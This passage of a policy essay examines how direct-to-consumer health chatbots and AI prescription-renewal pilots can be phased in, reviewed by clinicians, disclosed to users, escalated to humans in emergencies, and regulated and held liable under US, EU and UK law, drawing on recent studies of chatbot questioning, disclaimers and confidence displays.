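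| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and draft pelvic-floor exercise plans for women | A licensed physical therapist reviews each plan |

Acne creams and exercises can do less harm than a wrong heart medicine, though starting a treatment requires a diagnosis and renewing one usually doesn't. Utah has also accepted renewal pilots with much narrower lists of medicines than Doctronic's. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, excludes lithium and any medicine that needs new lab work or heart monitoring, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

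Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's sets numerical requirements for moving to the next phase. Holland & Knight report that Nolla's AI must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who don't qualify for the drug and must go straight to a physician. In the second phase, physicians review every case afterwards, and in the final phase they review at least 10%.

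A published threshold is a clear improvement, but it has to specify how to count. Doctronic would have failed a 95% threshold on its first reviewers' figure of 91%, but passed on the 97% that included second opinions. The hard-stop rule also provides little evidence if few such patients turn up. If only 10 do, catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. Nolla could settle this before launch by running several hundred invented hard-stop cases through the app.

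The state has also set up a network of outside evaluators to check the companies, including the Coalition for Health AI and Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center. Mark Sendak of the evaluator Vega Health told FOX 13 that they will assess a product's expected benefit, how it might fail and what evidence could change the decision to approve it. The licensing board now has a working group that helps the AI office review proposals, and the state's slides list Mello among its advisers. The state still decides which companies enter. The evaluators' value will depend on whether they see patient outcomes or only the companies' own agreement rates.

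### When to advance, hold or go back

A service outside Utah can use the same phases with firmer rules for moving to the next phase. It should set these rules before its first patient, separately for each group of medicines with similar risks. The final decision to move on should be made by someone whose pay doesn't depend on it.

**Advance** a group only when all of these are true:

- The number of clean cases, adjusted for the reviewers' detection rate, limits serious errors to the level set in advance. This might be 1% for an antihistamine and 0.1% for spironolactone.
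- The AI has caught every hard stop in at least 300 different test cases.
- Follow-up of patients shows no more harm than in a comparison group.
- An outside evaluator has checked the figures against the original records.

The group should stay in its current phase if any of this evidence is missing or late. A new model, a changed prompt or a new source of records should also stop the count until the AI has passed the tests again. Neither time spent in a phase nor a growing queue of customers should ever count as evidence.

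A pilot should **go back** to review before release when audits or patient reports suggest that the error rate has risen. With 300 audited cases a month, one serious error should lead only to a hold and a larger sample, because an AI with an acceptable error rate of 0.1% would produce at least one in about 26% of months. Two serious errors in a month are a reasonable trigger for going back at once, because the chance of at least two is only about 4% at that rate but about 80% if the true rate has risen to 1%. A death or hospital admission that the AI probably caused should also trigger an immediate return, without waiting for more audit data.

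Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it doesn't define an error rate that would return a group of medicines to Phase 1. Regulators may hesitate to shut down a service that thousands of people rely on, so an automatic return to Phase 1 for one group of medicines is more likely to happen when it is needed. The service also has to keep enough physicians on call for this. At 10,000 renewals a month, full review would take about 333 hours of physician time. A company that had already let its reviewers go would have to either leave patients without tablets or send out renewals it no longer trusted.

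## Telling users what they are getting and handing them to a person

When a service releases answers that no clinician has read, the user has to review them. The woman with a potassium level of 5.6 must notice that an answer leaves out her blood pressure tablets, decide whether "slightly high" is serious in her case, and work out how soon to act. This arrangement is older than ChatGPT. *Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care* (He, Zheng and Ding, 2023) reviewed 32 papers on health AI apps for the public. The app served only consumers in 24 of them, and connected consumers to a physician in only five.

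### What an unreviewed answer has to contain

The interface has to make up for some of the medical knowledge the woman lacks. Before advising her, the chatbot should ask for any missing fact that could change the advice, such as which tablets she takes. Its answer should open with the action: "Have this blood test repeated today." It should then list the signs that mean she should go to an emergency department instead, such as fainting, an irregular heartbeat or marked weakness. The chatbot should also state what information it lacks: "This advice doesn't take account of your kidney tests, because none are connected."

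Language models rarely ask patients for more information unprompted, even when they should. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models written cases in which a patient revealed information in stages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. With or without the instruction, they recommended a non-urgent medical visit more often than they asked for more information. The instruction reduced GPT-5.5's rate of missed urgent cases from 15.7% to 9.8%, but raised its rate of unnecessary referrals from 43.1% to 56.9%.

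The order of an answer matters too. When Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT began with self-care, listed many reasons to call 911, discussed possible causes and only then asked questions. A dizzy person may never reach the questions. If the chatbot is missing a fact it needs to advise the user, its answer should open by asking for it, with one line about the most dangerous signs.

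Users answer a chatbot's questions when they can see them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google chatbot that asks for context with the ordinary model behind it. In an early version, the questions sat inside long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One said, "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about." The final version put the questions in a separate column. It asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary model. The 130 participants found it more helpful and more relevant, but had no clear preference about which one to use in future. The researchers told participants not to act on the answers, so the study can't show whether better questions lead to better decisions.

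The choice of questions matters as much as their number. In simulated triage conversations, *ELICITED* (2026) found that only about 12% to 22% of the models' questions were about the details of a symptom. *MedClarify* (2026) describes software that chooses questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses. This raised its diagnostic accuracy by up to about 27 percentage points. Fixing the questions in advance is more predictable. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot took the right path in 99.1% of simulated exchanges, but in about 5% of cases the right flowchart wasn't among the three it ranked as most relevant. Results would probably be worse with real users, since simulated patients outperformed people in Bean's study.

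### What disclaimers achieve

Answers from AI models now seldom include an explicit disclaimer that the model isn't qualified to give medical advice. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models, though the 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from only one model. Across all years, disclaimers were rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and drug safety (2.5%) than in answers about symptoms (14.1%).

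A 2026 audit found more disclaimers, but it covered only mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 replies from 41 models and found a disclaimer in 11%. Twenty-one of the models included one in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. The overall figure doesn't establish that disclaimers are coming back, because they were already more common in mental health than in most other areas. Both teams tested the models directly, so they didn't count the fixed line, such as "AI can make mistakes", that many apps show under the chat.

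Advice to see a professional, which Sharma and colleagues didn't count as a disclaimer, is far more common. Flathers and colleagues found it in 95% of replies to messages written as a patient or caregiver. Advice that appears this often can't help users tell a harmless problem from a dangerous one.

Stronger warnings lower trust in chatbots. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards that explained particular risks with examples. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85, compared with 3.97 for those who saw the disclaimer, a difference that chance could explain).

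Lower trust isn't necessarily better calibrated, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the cards helped people tell good advice from bad. They measured people's attitudes, not their behavior. A disclaimer is worth including because it is true and easy to add, but a service shouldn't count it as protection against a wrong answer about potassium.

### Confidence scores, sources and plain language

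A confidence score seems more useful than a general warning because it can vary with the answer, but users disagree about what it means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer.

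The same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Confidence scores and source labels slightly changed first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. People who ask about their health often don't find out for weeks, so they may act on their first impression.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Colouring each word by its uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often. Uncertainty scores for each step of the AI's reasoning made people check less elsewhere. No display reliably improved accuracy, although with about 48 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Naming the missing fact is probably more useful than giving a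 percentage, because "I don't know which tablets you take" gives the woman something to correct.

Source links have a similar problem. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that citations raise trust in an answer. That would be justified if people checked them, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which participants rarely clicked the links. A service can make checking easier by showing the relevant passage next to the claim, but an accurate source about potassium in general still won't show that the advice is wrong for this woman.

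Many users need plain language. A national assessment cited by Hua and colleagues found that 36% of US adults had basic or below-basic health literacy. But a simpler answer can leave out important information. Flathers and colleagues described the same case of binge-eating disorder in a clinician's words and in a patient's casual ones, then asked models for recommendations. The models named the only drug with FDA approval for the condition in 92% of replies to the clinician's wording and 18% of replies to the patient's. There may be good reasons not to begin with a drug, but patients who don't know about it can't ask their doctor about it. Developers should therefore write the full answer first, shorten it, and check that the short version still includes the action, the deadline and the danger signs.

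A comprehension check shows whether the user understood the message. Liu and Liu suggest making such checks optional. The chatbot could ask "What will you do next, and by when?" and correct the user if she replies that she'll mention it at her next appointment. Doctors and nurses use a similar technique called teach-back. None of the experiments described here tested it in a health chatbot.

Even a successful check improves only understanding. Suppose it raises the share of users who understand that they need a blood test today from 70% to 90%, and that 60% of those who understand go for one (invented figures). The share who get tested rises from 42% to 54%. Another 36% understand that they need the test but don't get it, perhaps because they have no transport, money or clinic. To measure action, the service has to ask users a few days later what they did, and compare their answers with those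 of users who didn't get the check.

### What a company may say about its doctors

Most Americans want to know when AI explains their results, and laws in some states set a minimum for disclosure. Describing the doctors' role honestly is harder, because four similar phrases refer to very different services.

| Wording | What must be true | What a user may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| "Designed with doctors" | Doctors helped write the rules, test cases or marking criteria for the version now in use | A doctor will see her question |
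| "Doctors available" | A clinician licensed where she lives can take her case, and the screen shows the hours, usual wait and price | A doctor is already following the chat |
| "A doctor reviewed this answer" | A named doctor read this exact answer alongside her information and was free to change or reject it | The doctor examined her or saw her full record |
| "A doctor is responsible for your care" | A named doctor has accepted her as a patient, will follow up her result and has arranged cover for absences | The doctor also reads her later chats |

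OpenAI's work with more than 260 physicians supports only the first phrase. Amazon can use the second when a One Medical clinician is free to take the case. A company that audits a sample could truthfully write "Doctors check 5% of our answers after users receive them", but it can't label the other 95% "reviewed by a doctor".

The most useful label on a reviewed answer is specific: "Dr Patel read this answer and your medicine list at 2.10 pm. She did not see your kidney tests." If the software changes the answer afterwards, the label has to be removed. If the review hasn't happened yet, the user needs to know when it will happen and what to do in the meantime. A company whose reviewers catch very few planted errors shouldn't advertise the review.

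The screen should also show when a person takes over from the AI and when the AI resumes. Liu and Liu warn about "deceptive empathy", therapeutic-sounding language that makes a user feel cared for when no professional is accountable. A chatbot with a human name and a photograph of a doctor would make the confusion worse.

### The hand-over, step by step

Having doctors available helps a user little if the case never reaches one. For the woman with high potassium, a careful hand-over would work as follows.

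1. **Trigger.** A fixed rule sends every potassium result of 5.5 or more to a clinician. The user can also ask for a person at any time, without having to justify it.
2. **Urgency.** The rule sets a deadline, here one hour. If missing facts leave the urgency unclear, the shorter deadline applies.
3. **Recipient.** The case goes to a named clinician on duty who has a licence for the user's state. The sending team remains responsible until that clinician accepts it.
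4. **Summary.** The clinician gets the result and earlier ones, the woman's medicines, her symptoms in her own words, what the AI has already told her, what nobody has asked, and her phone number, location and language. The woman sees the summary first and can correct it, but the case doesn't wait for her to do so.
5. **Waiting.** The chatbot gives her the clinician's name and a time: "Dr Patel will call by 3 pm. If you faint or your heartbeat becomes irregular, call 911. If nobody has called by 3 pm, go to the urgent care clinic on Mill Street."
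6. **No answer.** If the first clinician hasn't accepted after 20 minutes, the case moves to a second one and a supervisor gets an alert. At night, a service without staff has to admit this at once and direct her to a nurse line or clinic that is open.
7. **Completion.** The case stays open until a clinician has spoken to the woman and recorded the plan. The next day somebody checks that she had the test. A delivered message or an unanswered call doesn't count.

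Small losses add up over these steps. Suppose the trigger works for 95% of the people who need it, a clinician accepts 95% of those cases in time and reaches 95% of those users, and 95% of the users reached follow the plan. Only about 81% (0.95⁴) of the people who needed help then get it. A company should publish the share of hand-overs completed by the deadline alongside any figure for how many it starts. This procedure is a proposal, and no study described here tested it as a whole.

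### Emergencies and suicidal crisis

An emergency shouldn't enter the clinicians' queue. The screen should show the instruction to call 911 at the top, with a button that dials, before any login, payment, consent form or comprehension check. A clinician employed by the service can phone as well, but the user mustn't wait for that call. The wording has to convey urgency, since Hua and colleagues found that when models got an urgent case wrong, they usually recommended care without conveying that it was urgent. If the user can't call, the chatbot should tell her to get someone nearby to do it.

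A suicidal crisis needs a different response, because a user who has confided in a chatbot may close it when it gives her a phone number. Liu and Liu recommend immediately acknowledging what she has written, without judgement, then assessing the risk, offering suitable crisis resources and passing her to human crisis support where it exists. In the US, the 988 lifeline takes calls and texts day and night, but anyone who has already taken pills or injured themselves needs 911. If the service has its own staff, one of them should stay with the user until a counsellor answers.

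Detection will sometimes fail, as it did when normal lab results made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear. Liu and Liu therefore favour cautious thresholds, which will show crisis resources to some people who don't need them. They also warn against locking a user out without giving her another source of help. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people preferred a chatbot to web search for companionship whichever warning they saw. Warnings won't keep lonely people away from chatbots, so the crisis response has to work inside the chat.

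### A sudden headache, described mildly

A man types, "Bit of a headache since the gym, came on pretty quick. Anything I can take?" The pain reached its peak within a minute, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. He plays it down because he is embarrassed to make a fuss.

In a poor version, the chatbot answers the question he asked. It recommends a painkiller, water and rest in a dark room, explains tension headaches and dehydration, and adds in the last paragraph that he should seek care for "severe or unusual symptoms". Below the chat is a notice that AI can make mistakes. He doesn't consider his headache severe, so he takes a tablet and lies down. Every sentence in the reply is defensible for most headaches after exercise, so a quick reviewer might have approved it.

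A better reply follows up on "came on pretty quick": "How long did the pain take to reach its worst: seconds, minutes or hours? If it peaked within about a minute, or it's the worst headache you've had, call 911 now. Also call if you have a stiff neck, vomiting, confusion, weakness or trouble seeing." The question gives him choices because people describe speed more consistently than severity.

He answers, "Under a minute I guess, but it's easing off." The chatbot stops asking about causes and says, "Call 911 now, and don't drive yourself. A headache that starts this fast can be a bleed around the brain, even if the pain is easing. This chat can't rule that out, but a hospital can." Below the message are a call button and a sentence he can read to the operator: "Sudden headache at the gym, worst within a minute." Two minutes later, the chatbot asks whether he has called. If he hasn't, it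 asks what is stopping him and whether anyone is with him.

Most people who get that 911 message won't have a bleed. The service accepts those false alarms because a missed bleed can kill, and it limits them by asking how quickly the headache came on instead of sending everyone with a headache to hospital.

### When warnings or "see your doctor" fail the user

Developers object that warnings and extra questions drive people to less careful tools. The danger is real, but its size depends on how much each step helps. Suppose a service gets 80% of users with an emergency to seek care, and an extra question raises this to 90%. Some of those users find the question annoying and switch to a tool that gets only 60% of them to care. The question still does more good than harm unless more than a third of them leave. In general, the share who leave must stay below

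(*c*₁ − *c*₀) ÷ (*c*₁ − *a*),

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the service's success rates without and with the extra step, and *a* is the other tool's rate. A general warning that raises success only from 80% to 81% does net harm if more than about 5% leave. These rates are invented, but they explain why a service should spend its users' patience on questions that change the advice. Liu and Liu similarly recommend stronger prompts for riskier requests instead of the same interruption for everyone, and want services to track how many users leave after a prompt.

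The alternative to a chatbot isn't always worse, either. Zhou and colleagues' risk cards made people less comfortable using a chatbot for medical questions relative to web search. In Bean's study, people who mostly searched the web named relevant conditions more often than chatbot users did. The researchers in these experiments did not record where annoyed users go.

"See your doctor" is little help to anyone who has no regular doctor, can't pay or can't take time off work. A useful referral names the kind of care, the deadline, a place that is open, the likely cost and what to say on arrival. For a repeat potassium test, the place might be an urgent care clinic or a community health centre that charges by income. US law requires nearly all emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in, whether or not they can pay, and a frightened user may not know that. If no affordable appointment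 exists before the deadline, the service should pass the user to its own clinician or admit that it has no good option, rather than repeat advice the user can't follow.

Translating the screen is not enough for users who write in a second language, because they may describe symptoms in less detail and an automatic translation can turn "the worst pain of my life" into "bad pain". Clinicians should check the translated danger signs in advance, and the hand-over should include the user's original words and a request for an interpreter. A service that can't provide an interpreter should tell users before the conversation starts, so they can choose to ask elsewhere.

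## Settling who is legally responsible

Suppose a doctor under contract to the service approves the draft that tells the woman with a potassium level of 5.6 to wait for her next appointment. Five days later she is in hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm. Whether she can claim compensation, and from whom, depends partly on decisions the company made before launch. It has to answer five questions:

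1. Is the product a medical device?
2. Is the service practising medicine?
3. What must it disclose to users?
4. Who answers for harm?
5. What may it do with health data?

The company should answer these questions in this order, because the early answers affect the later ones. A service that practises medicine, for example, needs licensed clinicians, owes its users a clinician's standard of care and often comes under federal health-privacy law. The answers differ between countries and between US states, and several were still changing in November 2026.

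### Wellness product or medical device

Under US federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, can infer that intent from advertising and from what the software does, so a disclaimer alone doesn't determine whether a product is a device. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* (2026), even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if it refers to diseases, has time-critical uses or seems to make clinical decisions.

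The FDA treats products that only promote a healthy lifestyle differently. The permitted claims quoted in Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) include help with weight loss, stress and the flow of "qi". An app that lists foods high in potassium could fall into this category. But an app that tells the woman her tablets explain her result, and that she can wait, is interpreting a possible sign of disease, however its terms of use describe it.

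FDA's January guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), exempts low-risk products intended only for wellness. The exemption now expressly covers wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or similar measures without entering the body. The readings must serve only wellness purposes, pose no safety risk and not replace an FDA-authorised device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026).

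The FDA updated its guidance on decision-support software the same day. Federal law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more the software is a "black box" to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device. A chatbot that advises the public can't use this exemption, because its users aren't health professionals. A company would have a weak case for calling its drafts recommendations to the reviewing doctor if the doctor has two minutes and no drug list, and the message then goes to a patient.

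The January documents add flexibility in certain areas without rewriting the FDA's policies, according to Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), although some commentators saw them as deregulation. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) points out that the documents also aren't legally enforceable. When the FDA decides not to enforce device rules against a product, an injured user can still sue.

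Neither document settles what to do about a general chatbot that gives medical advice when asked. On 18 August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a discussion paper that rates risk on two scales. Covington (2026) describes them as how strongly the software directs or takes an action, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Explaining what potassium is would score low on both scales, while telling the woman to wait would score high.

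The paper is not binding. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it asks 26 questions, some of them about AI agents. Comments closed on 19 October. One idea, which would matter to start-ups that build on another company's model, is that the model's developer could give the FDA a confidential technical file for device makers to refer to. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file wouldn't authorise any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

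Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, has drafted the PATIENT AI Act to divide AI health products more clearly between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. Higher-risk products would face more rigorous review. The bill would also let the FDA assess software changes on a rolling basis and create a way to pay for AI tools (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Rolling review suits products whose models change every few months, but it would protect patients only if each change went through new tests. Comments on the draft were due by 1 December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so Cassidy's party will no longer decide whether the bill advances.

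### Practising medicine, and what to disclose

States license doctors and define the practice of medicine. Their definitions usually cover diagnosing or treating a particular person, so a company needs no licence to publish general facts about potassium but might need one to advise this woman about her tablets. Many states also bar ordinary companies from employing doctors to practise medicine, so telehealth companies often contract with a separate, doctor-owned practice. The contract has to state which party controls the review.

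In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu place health education and preparing for a visit at the low-risk end of a continuum, and medication advice, diagnostic interpretation and guidance on when to seek care at the higher-risk end. A single session can cover both, so a company can't answer the licensing question once for the whole app.

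Since August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work but remain responsible for it. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and a professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it's unclear whether it covers a chatbot sold for "emotional support".

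Other states have followed. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites a count of 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed this year. At least five states restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy.

California has gone further on disclosure. Since January 2025, its law AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. Messages are exempt if a licensed provider reads and reviews them. The exemption is a sensible incentive to review, but the law sets no minimum time, so a clinic might claim it for a five-second glance. AB 3030 also doesn't cover a chatbot company that has no clinic.

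AB 489, in force since January 2026, does apply to such companies. It bars AI products from using titles, phrases or design features that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. Showing a human name next to a doctor's photograph would clearly risk violating the law. The state's licensing boards can act against the company, and each use of a prohibited term can count as a separate violation.

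A newer California law, also described by KFF, requires health facilities to make sure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will now be responsible for how AI behaves in care. A facility that told doctors to approve 240 drafts a day would have trouble showing that it protected their judgement. Utah's draft bill would address this problem more directly by defining meaningful review.

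Federal law could still override some of these rules. An executive order of December 2025 told agencies to look for state AI laws they could challenge, although Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* (2026) notes that it didn't take away states' power to regulate medical practice. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend state AI laws for at least three years, but Hooper Lundy reports resistance in both parties. KFF thinks broad preemption is less likely under a Democratic Congress. A company planning a launch in 2027 should therefore assume that state law will apply.

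### Licensing a provider or a function

If a service practises medicine, its AI does so without a licence. The Cicero Institute, whose model law would limit what regulators can forbid, wants states to issue such licences. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical commentary, describes version 2.1 of the proposal, which the institute posted on 25 September. The proposal would have states license companies to deliver clinical services through AI, including AI that diagnoses, treats and prescribes without a human supervising each case. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions this year, but neither state passed one.

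A new company would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Companies in a regulatory sandbox would have a cap on damages for pain and suffering. Each company would name a physician as medical director, but that physician wouldn't have "per-se professional liability" for what the AI produced.

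The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national doctors' organisation, opposes licensing AI as a physician. AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, published in November, gives the answer "Not AI" in its title. In March, AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) had proposed model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing. The AMA's governance framework of 13 October covers four topics: what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do under whose oversight, and who is accountable (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The framework is less absolute than the March resolution. A footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes allows for authorising an AI system "in a defined clinical capacity", as long as nobody calls that a licence to practise medicine.

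Both sides therefore accept that an AI could gain authority by performing well. They disagree about how much one approval should cover. Under the AMA's approach, a state could let a system renew cholesterol tablets but forbid it from interpreting potassium results. The Cicero licence attaches to a company and could cover much more.

The Cicero proposal has one real advantage for patients. Under it, a provider–patient relationship exists when an AI service treats someone who relies on it, so the woman would be suing a provider with recognised duties. With an unlicensed chatbot, she might first have to prove that it owed her a duty. The 90-day rule is much harder to defend. A deadline stops a hostile board from blocking a product through delay, but an understaffed office's failure to respond is not evidence that an AI is safe. A better rule would require the state to give its reasons by day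 90 and let the company appeal.

### Europe and the UK

In the EU too, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, while lifestyle and wellbeing apps are not devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body has to assess products in these classes before sale. An app that interpreted the woman's potassium would probably need that assessment.

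The EU AI Act builds on this classification. AI medical devices that need an independent assessment count as high-risk, and so do systems for triaging emergency patients. A wellness chatbot usually doesn't, though it must still make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the AI effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

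- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every answer, so sampled audits and a stop button might satisfy it for a low-harm output. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so an unsupported contractor with 40 cases in her queue would be unlikely to qualify.

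The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The device rules already apply. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed lighter device rules under which Article 14 would no longer apply directly to medical devices. A company should follow that proposal closely, but it would be unwise to drop human oversight from its product design in the hope that the proposal passes.

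The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain mainly under regulations made in 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Many software devices still fall into the lowest risk class, which lets makers assess their own products. The MHRA said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. The agency plans stricter classes for software, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care. The commission's call for evidence also asked how to divide responsibility between companies, health organisations and individuals.

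### One wrong answer, three possible defendants

In the US, the woman in hospital could sue the clinician, the service and the company that developed the model. As Sheppard Mullin notes, courts haven't fully settled how to treat AI in such cases, but existing law suggests the main arguments.

| Defendant | Possible claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | A competent doctor would have checked her tablets before telling her to wait | The draft didn't mention the tablets, and the drug list was on another screen |
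| Service | It designed a review that was bound to miss errors, and advertised it as a doctor's check | The clinician was an independent contractor, and the terms of use excluded liability |
| Model developer | The model was defective, or came without adequate warnings | The service chose how to use it, and a doctor approved the answer |

The claim against the clinician is the most familiar. A doctor owes a duty of care once a doctor–patient relationship exists, and courts can find that one exists even if the two never met, provided the doctor took part in a decision about that particular patient's care. Approving a personal message to a patient probably counts as taking part, but writing general rules for the chatbot probably doesn't.

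A company normally answers for its employees' negligence but not for an independent contractor's. The company may lose that protection if it presents the contractor as its own doctor and the patient reasonably believes this. The statement "Our doctors review your results" would help the woman's lawyer argue that it did. She could also sue the service for its own mistakes, such as putting the drug list on a separate screen or setting an unrealistic pace. The logs would be important evidence, because a company that had measured a detection rate of 30% and changed nothing would have a record that it knew about the danger. This could tempt companies not to measure the rate, although a court might consider that negligent too.

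Claims against the developer are the least predictable, partly because US courts haven't agreed on whether software is a product. If it is, an injured person may be able to claim for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. Baker Donelson reports that claimants are already pursuing product-liability theories in lawsuits. The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles the question there by treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes defects easier to prove when the technology is very complex.

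In each case the woman must also show that the wrong advice caused her injury, by persuading the court that with correct advice she would probably have had the test in time for treatment. The defendants could argue that she had ignored earlier reminders, or that her kidneys were already failing. Users of a chatbot with no clinic behind it may find even the first step difficult. Xie and colleagues call this the "diffusion of accountability", and propose recording the platform, model, time and data sources behind AI advice that patients bring to a doctor. The woman would also need the transcript to prove what the chatbot told her.

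### What terms of use can exclude

Terms of use can set age limits and describe what the product is for. In the US, they often send disputes to private arbitration, which changes who decides the case and usually keeps it out of public view, but doesn't remove the claim. Accurate terms can also help a company show that it warned users about a limitation.

They are much less effective at excluding responsibility for injury. US states vary, but courts generally won't enforce a waiver of gross negligence or deliberate harm, and many are reluctant to enforce waivers of ordinary negligence in medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. A company offering a general chatbot might argue that it isn't a hospital and that nobody has to use its product.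 That argument would be harder to make for a service whose doctors approve individual answers. Doctronic would have had the same difficulty defending its malpractice disclaimer, which Utah officials asked it to delete.

The law is clearer in the UK, where the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents businesses from excluding or limiting their liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. The EU's product-liability directive likewise bars makers from using contracts to avoid liability under the directive. Terms of use also can't reclassify a medical device as a wellness product or stop a regulator from acting on misleading advertisements.

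Contracts that users never see can matter more. Suppose a court awards the woman $1 million and divides the fault among the three defendants. An indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses, can then change who pays.

| Contracts | Developer pays | Service pays | Clinician pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnification | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Service covers the developer | $0 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
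| Clinician also covers the service | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Courts don't enforce every such clause, and malpractice insurance often excludes liability that a doctor has accepted only by contract. A clinician could therefore lose her savings over a fault that the court attributed mostly to others. The woman could also lose compensation if the person who owes it can't pay. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's liability framework of 29 October targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

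### When the reviewer takes the blame

A nominal reviewer could take the blame for a system she doesn't control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. With the numbers from earlier examples, a doctor would review 240 drafts a day, 2% of them containing a harmful error, and catch 30% of those errors. She would miss about 3.4 a day, or roughly 740 in a working year of 220 days. If only one in 1,000 of the missed errors led to a claim (an invented rate), she would face about three claims every four years.

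Doctors already fear being held responsible for AI's outcomes. In Medical Economics, an AMA attorney described a "prevailing sentiment" that physicians who engage with AI are ultimately responsible for its outcomes. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected in 2024 that a federal anti-discrimination rule left the clinician "solely" liable for a biased algorithm, according to Law360.

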